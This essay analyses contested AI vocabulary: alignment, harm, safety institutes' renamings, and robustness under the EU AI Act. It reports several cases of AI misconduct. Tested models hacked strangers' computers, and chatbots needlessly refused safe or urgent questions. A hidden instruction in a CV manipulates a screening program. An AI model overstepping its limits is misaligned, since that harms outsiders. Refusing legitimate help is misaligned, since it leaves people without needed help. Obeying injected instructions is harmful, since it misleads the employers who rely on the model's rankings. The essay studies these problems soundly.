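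The theory also implies that developers will retreat to the narrow meaning when challenged. Someone could test this by collecting public challenges to companies' claims and counting how often it happens. OpenAI made a broad boast on its launch page and narrower claims in its system card, roughly as the theory predicts, although critics also ask companies to publish the limits of their tests. Anthropic moved in the other direction, from the narrow reading, on which its models had done what the test asked, to a broader one that made the company look worse.

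Confessing may also win trust, as a defender of the theory could reply, but if retreating and not retreating both confirm the theory, it predicts nothing. The theory would be easier to defend if its proponents made predictions in advance, for example that companies will use "aligned" without qualification more often in advertisements than in technical documents.

LaCroix and colleagues' description of the tests is also partly out of date. Anthropic does much more than ask whether raters like a model's answers. It puts the model through long simulated jobs, changes the evidence halfway through and records what the model does. The results can also have consequences, since OpenAI gave up a release over them. Yet Anthropic admits that its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation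 with signs of reality. It describes building tests that show how a model will behave in actual use as an unsolved problem. Passing the current tests therefore doesn't justify calling a model "aligned" without saying in what respect.

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes an assurance problem. Finding out whether a model is trustworthy is a separate task from making it trustworthy, and possibly a harder one. The post argues that when developers say a model is aligned, they really mean that it seems aligned to them.

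### Whether to split the word

The forum post with the polls proposes replacing "alignment" with two terms. "Aimability" would mean getting an AI to do what its makers or users intend, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" would mean choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. The writer fears that, as long as one word covers both, researchers will work on aimability, where measurable improvements are easier to publish, and leave the choice of goals to whoever happens to take it on. The post compares the present vocabulary to a discipline called "Gud Car Studies" that combines people who design engines with people who write navigation software.

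The terms fit the swindler's case well, since his assistant is perfectly aimed at a terrible goal. They fit less well when makers and users disagree, because the post defines aimability by what the "creator/developer/owner/user" intends, and those can be four different people. Separating aim from goal also assumes that one can work on the aim without caring much about the goal. Grietzer (2024) doubts this in *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, because some values may be easy to teach with one training method and nearly impossible with another.

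Grietzer distinguishes six problems that people call "the alignment problem": preventing AI from taking over, making its reasoning intelligible, getting it to solve problems as specified, protecting human agency, teaching it what humans value, and producing good results for society in the long run. Researchers who use one word for all six can assume a theory of how the problems are related without defending it. For example, many mainstream researchers count more reliable software as progress on alignment, while people worried about a takeover dismiss the same work as ordinary product development relabeled as alignment. Grietzer wants both sides to explain how reliability affects the risk of a takeover, a question they can avoid by using the same word for both.

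He is especially critical of the view that teaching an AI human values would solve the other problems. Complete knowledge of someone's values may be unnecessary, since people treat their friends well without knowing everything their friends care about. It is also insufficient, because an AI could understand human values perfectly and not care about them, just as a swindler can understand what his victims value.

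Baum keeps the word "alignment" but asks people to specify three things: the aim, such as safety, ethics or legality; whether they are judging outcomes or how the AI carries out its task; and whether the AI answers to an individual or a group. The July and September verdicts on Claude would have been easier to compare in this form. Anthropic could have written that the models pursued the outcome it had assigned but failed in execution, because they harmed outsiders along the way.

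Baum's definitions can still produce odd results. He defines safety as resistance to harmful malfunctions in "foreseeable and intended" uses. A program built for terrorists to attack power stations is therefore safe if it never malfunctions, though it is unethical. Baum accepts this because he wants to keep safety separate from morality. But by the same definition, the conduct of Anthropic's models on the internet might not count against their safety, because nobody intended them to be there. The same kind of conduct would count in the British institute's case, because it did intend internet access.

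One reader who replied to Grietzer defended the single broad word. "Ethics" covers everything from rules for allocating donor organs to the question of whether moral claims can be true, yet it is still useful to hear that somebody studies ethics, and "alignment" is no worse as a name for a field. This is a good argument for keeping the word as a field's name, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a model described as "aligned". Another reply questioned whether the word suits today's chatbots at all, since an axe isn't aligned with the person who swings it. Someone who agreed that the whole family of problems needs a name pointed out that a workshop at a large machine learning conference already used "alignment" mostly to mean getting models to perform tasks reliably. The people who first worried about alignment may therefore no longer be able to decide what the word means.

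## Harm and safety: harmless chatbots and renamed institutes

Developers usually want a chatbot to be harmless as well as aligned. In training, "harmless" describes text that raters would accept or a written rule would allow. In ethics and law, harm is something that happens to somebody, so a reply can be harmless in one sense and harmful in the other.

### Worse off than what?

Philosophers most often define harm using the counterfactual comparative account, under which an act harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. A driver who breaks a cyclist's leg harms her because her leg would otherwise be healthy.

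The comparative account goes wrong when a second cause would have done the same damage. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a military drone near two camps. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill them all. The drone is meant to protect the refugees but bombs their camp by mistake. The refugees would have died anyway, so by the comparative account the drone did not harm them, though almost anyone would say it did.

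Under the account, an act can also count as harm when most people would see none. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a case in which Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. Bob would have been happier with the clubs, so her decision counts as harm, although she has only failed to benefit him. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions.

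### Two drugs that save equal numbers

Richens and colleagues turned the comparative account into a formula. It needs a default action to compare with, such as giving a placebo. If a doctor takes action a and the patient ends up with outcome y, then

harm = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the patient might have had under the default. P(y* | a, y) is the chance of that outcome given what actually happened, and U measures how good an outcome is for the patient. The maximum leaves out cases in which the patient would have done no better. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

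Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A risky drug cures 80% and kills 20%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients on each drug, assuming the risky drug is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered untreated and those who would not.

| | Mild drug | Risky drug |
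|---|---|---|
| Would have survived untreated, and survive | 500 | 400 |
| Would have died untreated, but survive | 300 | 400 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 200 | 100 |
| Would have survived untreated, but die | 0 | 100 |
| All survivors | 800 | 800 |

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the mild drug has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of 0, while the risky drug has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which equals the amount each drug raises the survival rate. Richens and colleagues prove that this equality always holds. A program that only maximizes survival therefore scores the two drugs equally.

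To give it one, they subtract λ times the harm from the patient's utility, where λ expresses how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid causing harm. Setting λ means deciding how much worse it is to kill someone than to let someone die. If λ is 1, the mild drug scores 0.8 and the risky drug 0.7. They write that doctors systematically favor the mild drug. But a patient can't know which row of the table she is in, and her chance of living is the same with either drug. With λ at 1, the program would still choose the mild drug if it saved only 750 people in 1,000, which would give her a lower chance of living than the risky drug.

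A clinical trial alone could not show how many patients either drug harms. It would show that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive, which is consistent with any number of harmed patients from 0 to 200 in 1,000. To find the actual number, one has to know how the drug works.

The risky drug also kills 100 patients who would have died of the disease, and, as with the refugees, the formula counts none of them as harmed. For such cases, Richens and colleagues offer a second version of the formula that ignores an act's effect on the rival cause. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. The second version compares what happened with a case where Alice leaves the clubs alone and Eve still steals nothing, because Eve stole nothing in reality. Bob would then have his clubs, so this version counts Alice as having harmed him.

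Sometimes, though, the purpose of an act is to affect the rival cause. Richens and colleagues compare two stories. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach them, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. The same equations describe both stories, but many people think the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. Richens and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of harm: direct harm, which leaves out what Eve would have done, and total harm, which includes it. Whether Alice harmed Bob depends on which kind is meant, so "harm" has more than one meaning even when a formula defines it.

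Beckers and colleagues prefer a single definition, which compares the outcome with a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than that level. They handle the refugees with a more elaborate definition of causing, which lets us hold some facts fixed as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the rebels never attacked, the refugees would have lived if the drone had not bombed them. So the bomb caused their deaths, and death is worse than any sensible default.

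People can disagree about the default, and Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage of their definition. They describe a hospital whose software is better than doctors at finding brain tumors but misses one that a doctor would probably have caught. The patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a doctor would have done. The hospital compares it with what could have happened under its policy of using the software, which is the best policy available. Each side can accept the other's facts, and the definition makes clear that their remaining dispute is over the default, though it doesn't specify which default a court should use.

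The two teams criticize each other. Beckers and colleagues think their rivals need a better account of causation, while Richens and colleagues think no single formula can fit both the thief and the shooter. Under both approaches, somebody still has to decide what the person was entitled to expect, which is a moral question.

### "Harmless" as a property of text

In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a chatbot to be helpful and harmless. For harmlessness, they asked paid workers to provoke the model into bad behavior and then pick the more harmful of two replies. They mostly let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. Later that year the researchers replaced these human judgments with written principles, and had a language model choose the reply that better fit them.

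Both methods compare one text with another, rather than comparing what happened to a person with what would otherwise have happened. Usually nobody is harmed, because the worker who asks for bomb-making instructions doesn't plan to make a bomb. A slur counts as a harmful output even if the only person who reads it is a tester who has seen many like it and isn't bothered.

Developers reasonably judge a reply by what texts of its kind tend to cause, because they can't track the effects of each one. A speed limit works in much the same way, since it applies even on an empty road. But "harmless" can mislead readers who take it as a promise about consequences, because a refusal to answer easily passes as harmless text even when refusing leads to harm. Bai and colleagues found that their raters had rewarded evasive replies.

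Suppose a hospital replaces its night telephone nurse with a chatbot. A father asks how many of his painkillers would be dangerous for a two-year-old, because some are missing from the packet. The chatbot takes this for a question about deliberate poisoning and refuses to answer. A rater might mark the refusal as harmless, but if the nurse would have sent him straight to the emergency department, the child may be much worse off.

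Whether the refusal harmed the child depends on the default. If the father had asked a general-purpose chatbot that owed him nothing, one could call the refusal a failure to help, like Alice's decision to keep the golf clubs. Richens and colleagues point out that keeping the clubs would harm Bob if Alice were a shop clerk and he had already paid for them. The hospital's chatbot is in the clerk's position. As more people rely on chatbots for advice they used to get elsewhere, it becomes harder to treat a refusal as neutral.

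A model that refused every question would pass any test that checked only for harmful text, so researchers also count needless refusals. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Meta's Llama 2, released that year, refused 38% of them outright when it ran with its standard instructions, apparently because it reacted to the everyday sense of words like "kill" rather than the technical one. The result doesn't tell us how current models behave, but the method still shows what a test for harmful text leaves out. However, it counts every refusal equally, although some could do far more harm than making a programmer spend a minute looking up a command.

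### Harms to groups

Fairness researchers use "harm" more broadly. In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished allocative harms, in which a system withholds an opportunity or resource from a group, from representational harms, in which it demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out. New York's bias audits test for allocative harms, because an impact ratio compares groups' selection rates. Many people saw a representational harm when PULSE turned an image of Barack Obama into one of a white man, although nobody lost a job or a loan as a result.

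The counterfactual account handles allocation easily. If a program rejects an applicant whom the employer's old procedure would have hired, she is worse off than under the default. With the picture of Obama, it is hard to say who is worse off, or by how much. One answer is that many such pictures together do harm by shaping what people expect a president or an engineer to look like, which can be checked by looking for those effects. Another is that being demeaned is bad even if it has no further effects, so looking for effects cannot test this answer.

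In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) cite a list of AI harms by Weidinger and colleagues that ranges from hateful content and leaked private data to the energy used in training. In their summary of the list, representational harms include "internal biases in models". By that standard, a bias in a model that nobody has used yet would already be a harm, whereas Richens and colleagues would count it at most as a possible cause of harm.

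### What the institutes dropped along with "safety"

If safety means freedom from serious harm, the word has all of these ambiguities and more. People who worry about AI safety may fear that a chatbot will write something offensive, that a system will fail by accident, that criminals or hostile states will misuse it, or that it will escape human control and wipe out humanity. Someone can be very worried about one of these and dismiss another.

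Britain's AI Safety Institute started with a broad remit. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (November 2, 2023), the UK government said the institute would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The government also promised tools for checking training data for bias.

On February 14, 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how people could use AI to make chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also get a new team on criminal misuse. In the same press release, Peter Kyle, then the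 technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start.

These statements are consistent only if the institute had never done much about bias, in which case the 2023 announcement had promised more than the institute meant to deliver. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programs in his department, including a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias. He also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this. The press release had given only examples of misuse. "Security" usually means protection against enemies, so the new name suggests a narrower job than the one Kyle described.

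On June 3, 2025, U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But the department gave the new center mostly national security work. The center would test models under voluntary agreements with developers, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' systems and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The department named no project it would end, and used the word "safety" only in the institute's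 old name.

| Official position | Bias and offensive output | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | Included | Included among "all the risks" | Included |
| Britain, 2025 | Left to other programs | Main focus | Absent from the press release, included in Kyle's letter |
| United States, 2025 | Not mentioned, apart from the complaint about "censorship" | Main focus | Not mentioned |

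MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the American institute's new name on behalf of an advocacy group as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The research institute AI Now thought the British institute's new name signaled a turn toward using advanced AI in defense, and warned that such systems have security weaknesses. On that view, an institute for AI security could end up encouraging an unsafe use of AI.

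The several senses of "safety" probably made both changes easier. Someone who associates the word with chatbots that lecture their users will take a "safety institute" for a censorship office, and may want to abolish it even if they don't object to testing whether models will help with nerve agents. Dropping the word let both governments keep the weapons tests and distance themselves from disputes over speech. But the new names don't cover accidents very well, and "demonstrable" could exclude a danger until it has done damage. By 2026 the danger was easier to demonstrate, because Anthropic's models had broken into strangers' computers during tests. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American center, has since issued advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing models, which is safety work in the engineer's sense.

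The center has changed its name again. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a body that helps industry harness "commercial SI systems", where the 2025 statement had "commercial AI systems". Giella explains that AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. People who fear human extinction usually have that kind of system in mind. A federal document on the safety of superintelligence could now be about ordinary AI, such as a program that sorts tax forms.

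None of these names indicates how well the center works. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the center's staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), adds that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Both headlines still call it a center for AI safety, presumably because readers would not recognize another name. Britain's AI Security Institute has moved to the Cabinet Office and now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", a phrase that includes neither "safety" nor "security".

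### Should "AI safety" cover every harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would have kept the 2023 list. They define AI safety research as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and using AI. They think most researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that many talk and act as if the field were about catastrophes caused by future systems, or were a branch of safety engineering. On either view, work on bias, privacy and misinformation seems marginal or falls outside the field.

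Harding and Kirk-Giannini are arguing about which concept it would be best to have, so current usage can't refute them. They give two main reasons for the wide definition. First, it brings out what the research has in common. A safety test may check whether a model will write hate speech or explain how to make a dangerous chemical, and developers filter both kinds of material out of training data. Second, it makes people compare projects by how much harm they would prevent, instead of ruling some out by topic. Harding and Kirk-Giannini insist that they aren't interested in terminology for its own sake. The boundaries of a field affect who gets funding, who reads whose work and whom governments consult about AI safety.

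People who reserve the word "safety" for preventing catastrophe can reply that extinction would be permanent, and that a wide definition lets a company count its profanity filter as progress on safety. The second point is a real risk, but a wide definition doesn't imply that all harms are equally bad. Someone who thinks extinction matters a thousand times more than biased hiring can still say so and ask for most of the funding. They would have to justify that request by comparing the harms, not by defining safety to exclude biased hiring.

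A better objection is that different kinds of work can share a label without belonging in the same institution. Fire brigades and restaurant inspectors both work for public safety, and no one wants to merge them. Britain's decision to move work on bias to other programs could be sensible if those programs have enough staff and money. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have a stronger case about advice than about organization, because ministers who hear about AI risks only from a security institute may forget that there are other kinds of risk.

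Their definition also depends on "harm", the word Bradley wanted to give up. Research on needless refusals is safety research if the hospital's chatbot harmed the child by refusing to answer, but product development if it merely failed to help. A definition this broad can't settle such cases without specifying a default.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, wrote that Anthropic had built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity and was now losing allies who had helped create it.

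The phrase "safe AI company" could mean a company that makes safe AI or an AI company that is itself safe. Test results would be evidence about the first, but the signers cited none. They wrote that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI before anyone else, despite its own warnings that people could lose control of such AI or that a few could use it to gain too much power. They added that the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff and has weakened its pledges, and they accused it of a "reckless attempt to amass power". These complaints are all about the company's conduct, so the signers seem to have meant that nobody should trust Anthropic with such a dangerous technology. That charge could still hold even if a model passed every test for harmful output.

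The announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), puts "safety" in quotation marks when it refers to the company's branding. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the organizers' more specific charges: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Readers can understand each charge without the word "safe" and can check it against the company's documents.

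The signers probably did not all mean the same thing. Nate Soares, who runs an institute devoted to the danger of superintelligence, presumably fears extinction. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, presumably objects to one company gaining control. Rumman Chowdhury, who works on the social effects of AI, and the head of the Authors Guild also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that the signers "disagree on almost everything" but all recognize the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good.

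The statement's wording helped to unite its supporters. The organizers accuse Anthropic of weakening safety bills, which suggests that they want stricter laws. But the complaint in the statement is about "self-serving regulation", which an opponent of strict laws can also sign. Chalmers warned that people may agree on a sentence only because they understand it differently. The supporters could still agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings, and that narrower claim is enough to support the complaint about branding.

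Whether Anthropic makes the world more dangerous depends on what would happen without it. The company has long argued that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, and that it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. As in the story of Alice and Eve, Anthropic sees itself as preventing something worse, while the signers see a thief who points at another thief. What its rivals would have done is no excuse if we count only direct harm, but it could be a complete excuse if we count total harm, provided that the rivals would have done worse and that Anthropic's presence in the race doesn't make them go faster.

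## Robustness: Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be robust. It doesn't define "robust", even though companies have to know what the law requires of them. High-risk systems include programs that rank job applicants, mark exams or assess people for loans, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

In everyday English, "robust" is praise. A robust coffee machine keeps working, and a robust old man is in good health. Statisticians and engineers use the word to mean that one thing stays about the same when another changes, which may be good or bad depending on what the two things are.

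### Typing errors, attacks and bad lighting

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber published a way to estimate an average that changes little when the data depart slightly from the statistician's assumptions. Suppose a clerk weighs a parcel five times and gets 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 kilograms, for a mean of 10. If the clerk types 100 instead of one of the 10s, the mean jumps to 28. In Huber's method, a reading's influence grows with its distance from the estimate, but only up to a limit. With a limit of 2 kilograms, the estimate moves only to 10.5, and it would be the same if the clerk had typed 1,000. The method is robust to a few wild errors, but not to a scale that adds 3 kilograms every time, because every reading then has the same error.

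Machine learning researchers often have an opponent in mind. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to notice could make a program misclassify a picture. A classifier f is adversarially robust at an input x, up to a distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs.

In a simple example, a lender's program scores each applicant using two numbers. It multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 4, adds a constant, and approves anyone whose score is above zero. One applicant scores 10. The quickest way to lower the score is to reduce the two numbers by amounts in the ratio 3 to 4. Each unit of distance in that direction lowers the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, so the nearest input that changes the decision is at a distance of 10 ÷ 5 = 2. Someone who wanted the applicant rejected would lower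 the first number by 1.2 and the second by 1.6, which takes 3.6 + 6.4 = 10 points off the score. The approval is robust to any change whose distance is less than 2.

The figure depends on how one measures distance. An attacker who can alter only the first number has to lower it by 3.3. If distance means the largest change to any single number, lowering both by just over 1.4 is enough. Small changes also add up when there are many inputs. In a picture with 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 1 or −1, changing every pixel by 0.001 can lower the score by 10.

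Programs can also fail when nobody is attacking them. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a program that diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as specialists did in development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. Researchers call such a change in the inputs a distribution shift. Robustness to it is a different property from adversarial robustness. Dim light alters thousands of pixels at once, often by far more than a small ε, so a program that withstands changes within ε may still fail in dim light. A program that copes well with dim light may also misread a picture that somebody has altered on purpose.

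### Robustness of what, to what?

Freiesleben and Grote's definition covers all these cases. It requires a target (what should stay the same), a modifier (what changes), a domain (how far the modifier may change) and a tolerance (how much the target may change). The target is robust if no change to the modifier within the domain changes the target by more than the tolerance.

For the eye program, the target could be the share of photographs it grades correctly, and the modifier could be the lighting. The domain might be every light level found in Thai clinics, and the tolerance three percentage points. If the program is right 90% of the time in good light and 86% in the dimmest clinic, it is not robust, even if few clinics are that dim.

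The definition does not require the target to be worth preserving. A program that rejects every loan applicant is perfectly robust, because no change to an application, accidental or malicious, can alter its answer. Freiesleben and Grote would reply that there is little point in studying the robustness of a model that performs badly. That is a good reason to check accuracy first, but the check would not catch a model that is accurate according to its owner's records and still unjust.

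Suppose a program that ranks job applicants takes points off for career breaks, which more women than men have had. If it does this for every CV layout, in every country and every year, the discrimination is robust. Freiesleben and Grote note that some researchers treat fairness as a kind of robustness, in which a prediction should not change when the person's sex or ethnicity does. This program would pass that test too, because the score stays the same if a tester changes "female" to "male" on an application and leaves the career break in.

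Robustness is sometimes a bad sign. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly led a program to its decision. Freiesleben and Grote cite a study in which such maps stayed much the same when the program changed, which suggests the maps did not explain the program.

According to *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026), the European Commission's expert group required trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. The group distinguished robustness from goodness, since it would not have needed to list "ethical" if "robust" had covered it.

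### What the article requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, tie that level to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which applies the Act to hiring software, reproduces these parts of the recitals.

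Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, matched the Act's terms with those of machine learning. They concluded that "robustness" in the Act roughly means what researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and that adversarial robustness falls under the Act's term "cybersecurity".

| Problem | The Act's term | The field's term |
|---|---|---|
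| Errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | Robustness | Non-adversarial robustness |
| Outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what the system does | Cybersecurity | Adversarial robustness |

A researcher who hears that European law requires robustness may therefore think first of the attacks that the Act puts under another heading.

The EU's texts mostly support this reading. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lists "poor robustness or accuracy" separately from "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties". But a recital in the original Act describes "technical robustness and safety" as including resilience against attempts to alter a system for unlawful use.

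Other writers on the Act use the word more widely. In its discussion of misuse, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) takes robustness to mean that a system keeps working as intended when "users or third parties" deliberately try to get around its safeguards. It deals with accidental failures elsewhere. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) uses the word to cover changing data, attacks and broken components, as well as safe recovery. Its checks include whether developers have tested the system under extreme loads, monitor incoming data for changes, and have deliberately caused faults to see how the system responds.

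Whether a problem is classed as one of robustness or cybersecurity has practical effects. One recital lets providers of some digital products demonstrate the cybersecurity that Article 15 requires, but not the robustness, by complying with a separate EU law on product cybersecurity. The article also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, whereas the recitals call for cybersecurity "appropriate to the risks". Read literally, the Act therefore requires more protection against accidental errors than against deliberate attacks, which lawmakers presumably did not intend. A court could avoid that result by reading "possible" in light of the "appropriate level" that the article sets for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

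Some cases are hard to classify as either robustness or cybersecurity problems. An applicant might hide an instruction in white text on a CV, telling the screening program to rank it first. That looks like an attack, although the applicant had permission to submit a CV. Another applicant might fill a CV with words known to raise its score. Freiesleben and Grote would call this gaming, and many career advisers would call it good preparation. Article 15 mentions errors that arise from a system's interaction with people, so the second case may come under robustness and the first under cybersecurity, though both applicants are trying to get a higher ranking.

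Nolte and colleagues also discuss the choice of metric. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time in normal conditions and 85% in bad ones, while another is right 80% and 78% of the time. The second is more robust if robustness means a small drop in performance, but the first is the better choice for use in bad conditions. Freiesleben and Grote point out that making a model resist attacks can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a provider may have to give up some of one required quality to get more of another.

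### What a provider could claim

Suppose a company tests the program that marks applicants down for career breaks. When testers add spelling mistakes or change the layout of CVs, the shortlist stays the same in 98% of trials. If a server fails, a backup takes over within a minute. But an instruction hidden in a CV gets an unqualified applicant onto the shortlist in 40% of trials.

| Meaning of "robust" | Could the company call the program robust? |
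|---|---|
| Resists deliberate changes to the input | No |
| Copes with errors and faults, as Nolte and colleagues read the Act | Probably, but it must deal with the hidden instructions under cybersecurity |
| Copes with errors, faults and attacks, as in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* | Only in part |
| Dependable and good at its job, as a buyer might assume | No, because it can shortlist unqualified people and marks down career breaks |

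Article 15 also requires cybersecurity, so the company can't escape the law by choosing a convenient meaning of "robust". It could still call the program "robust" in a brochure, cite the results for spelling mistakes as support, and leave an employer believing that nobody can trick the program. None of these tests would require the company to mention the career breaks. Article 15 deals with bias mainly where a system learns from its own biased outputs, and the main duties to look for bias are in Article 10, on data.

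Filling in Freiesleben and Grote's four blanks would give a less impressive but more useful sentence: "In 98% of trials, the shortlist stayed the same when we added up to three spelling mistakes to each CV." The Act already requires a provider's instructions to state the level of robustness it has tested, but doesn't specify what form the statement should take.

A British court had to decide what a similar claim meant for ordinary software. The Post Office blamed its branch operators for shortfalls shown by its accounting system, Horizon, and prosecuted hundreds of them. When they blamed Horizon, the Post Office replied for years that the system was not perfect but was "robust". In *Bates v Post Office*, both sides asked the court how far this was true, then disagreed about what the word meant. The branch operators suggested that it had more to do with public relations than performance, and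 the Post Office needed extra time when the judge asked for its definition. Mr Justice Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, defined robustness as the ability "to withstand or overcome adverse conditions" and added that it does not mean perfection. He found no great difference between the two experts' definitions, yet the Post Office's expert thought Horizon highly robust and the branch operators' expert did not. The Post Office's expert had also counted safeguards outside the system, such as wrong entries being noticed by branch operators, who had to pay for the errors. The *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), written for the Post Office after it saw a draft of the judgment, conceded that it had "lost on virtually every point". The one consolation was that the judge accepted that the current version of Horizon was "relatively robust".

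### Late standards and the case for an open term

The Act leaves the details to harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU officially lists a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Providers may also show in some other way that they comply.

These standards are late. Article 15 was supposed to apply to hiring programs and similar systems from August 2, 2026. In July the European Union postponed this to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have the standards before the requirements took effect.

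A product already on sale before the deadline can generally stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly. A company might therefore put off a major repair to a fragile product, because the repair could make the requirements apply. The requirements may also come to differ between products, since the Commission can limit Article 15 where another EU law protects people at least as well.

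There are good reasons to leave "robust" open in the Act itself. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticizes the provisions as insufficiently specified and calls for standards that suit the context, but a single number in the Act would have suited very few contexts. A distance of 2 means something different for a loan application than for an X-ray, and a hospital should tolerate fewer errors than someone filtering junk email. Attackers also invent new methods faster than legislators can respond. Even a law best known for changing some dates took the EU from the autumn of 2025 until July 2026 to pass. Developers might also have copied a fixed threshold into software for decisions it was never meant to cover, as they did with the four-fifths rule.

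This defense works only if the standards do define the term, and part of that definition is not technical. Engineers can measure how often a spelling mistake keeps a qualified applicant off the shortlist, but their measurements can't determine how often that is acceptable. If a standards committee writes "5%" into an annex, it has decided how many people may lose a chance at a job for no good reason. Lawmakers could reasonably let the committee choose the test but set that number themselves, or at least require the committee to publish its reasons.

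## Proposals for a clearer shared vocabulary

Some people have proposed official definitions to remedy the confusions in the earlier cases. International committees have had one for "bias" since 2021, while European committees are still working out what "robust" requires of a hiring program. Other people want to give measurements neutral names, to make writers explain what they mean each time, or to work through a fixed list of questions whenever two groups disagree.

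### Official definitions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint documents on AI, including ISO/IEC 22989, which sets out general vocabulary. Their technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021) gives advice rather than requirements. It defines bias as a "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others, as quoted in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024).

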